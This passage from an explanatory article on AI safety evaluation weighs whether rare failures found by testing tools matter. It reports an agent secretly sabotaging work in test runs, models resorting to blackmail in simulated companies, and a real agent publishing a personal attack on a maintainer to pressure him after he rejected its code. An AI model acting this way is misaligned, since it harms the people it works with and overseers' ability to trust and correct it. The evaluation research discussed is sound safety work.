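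Newer models tended to do better on both measures, and any two tests on which models have steadily improved would rank them similarly. Comparing models released at about the same time would help control for this, as would comparing WildChat results with Petri's separate scores for deception or self-preservation instead of its total. The choice of judge seems to matter less. When Sheahan and Carroll used o3, an older OpenAI model, as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, though both judges were OpenAI models and could share a bias towards the company's style.

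### Does a failure matter if nobody has met it?

With enough attempts, a tester can probably make any model misbehave, perhaps in a situation that no user will ever create. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They used Petri to look for serious misconduct by AI agents, and tailored the details of their scenarios to particular models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. The researchers caution that a model's low rate of misconduct may only mean that they hadn't found the version of the scenario in which it would misbehave.

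The objection is convincing for minor faults. A developer with limited time should usually fix a common annoyance before an occasional reply in Russian that turned up in a search.

How much a rare failure matters depends on its severity. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* points out that on the gravest subjects, even a low rate of persuading people can cause serious harm. If a context accounts for one in a billion messages and the model encourages suicide in 20% of those cases, ChatGPT's traffic would produce such a reply about every two days. The developer can decide that this is worth fixing without knowing the precise rate.

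But severity doesn't justify attention to every imaginable disaster. Lynch and colleagues, who call their findings "early warning signs", say that a finding's weight depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. A few similar conversations in the logs show that the situation occurs, but finding none in a million messages doesn't rule it out, because there could still be up to 7,800 such messages a day at ChatGPT's volume.

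Some behaviour that first looked contrived now has a real-world parallel. Lynch and colleagues had earlier reported that models resorted to blackmail in simulated companies. They now cite a case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.
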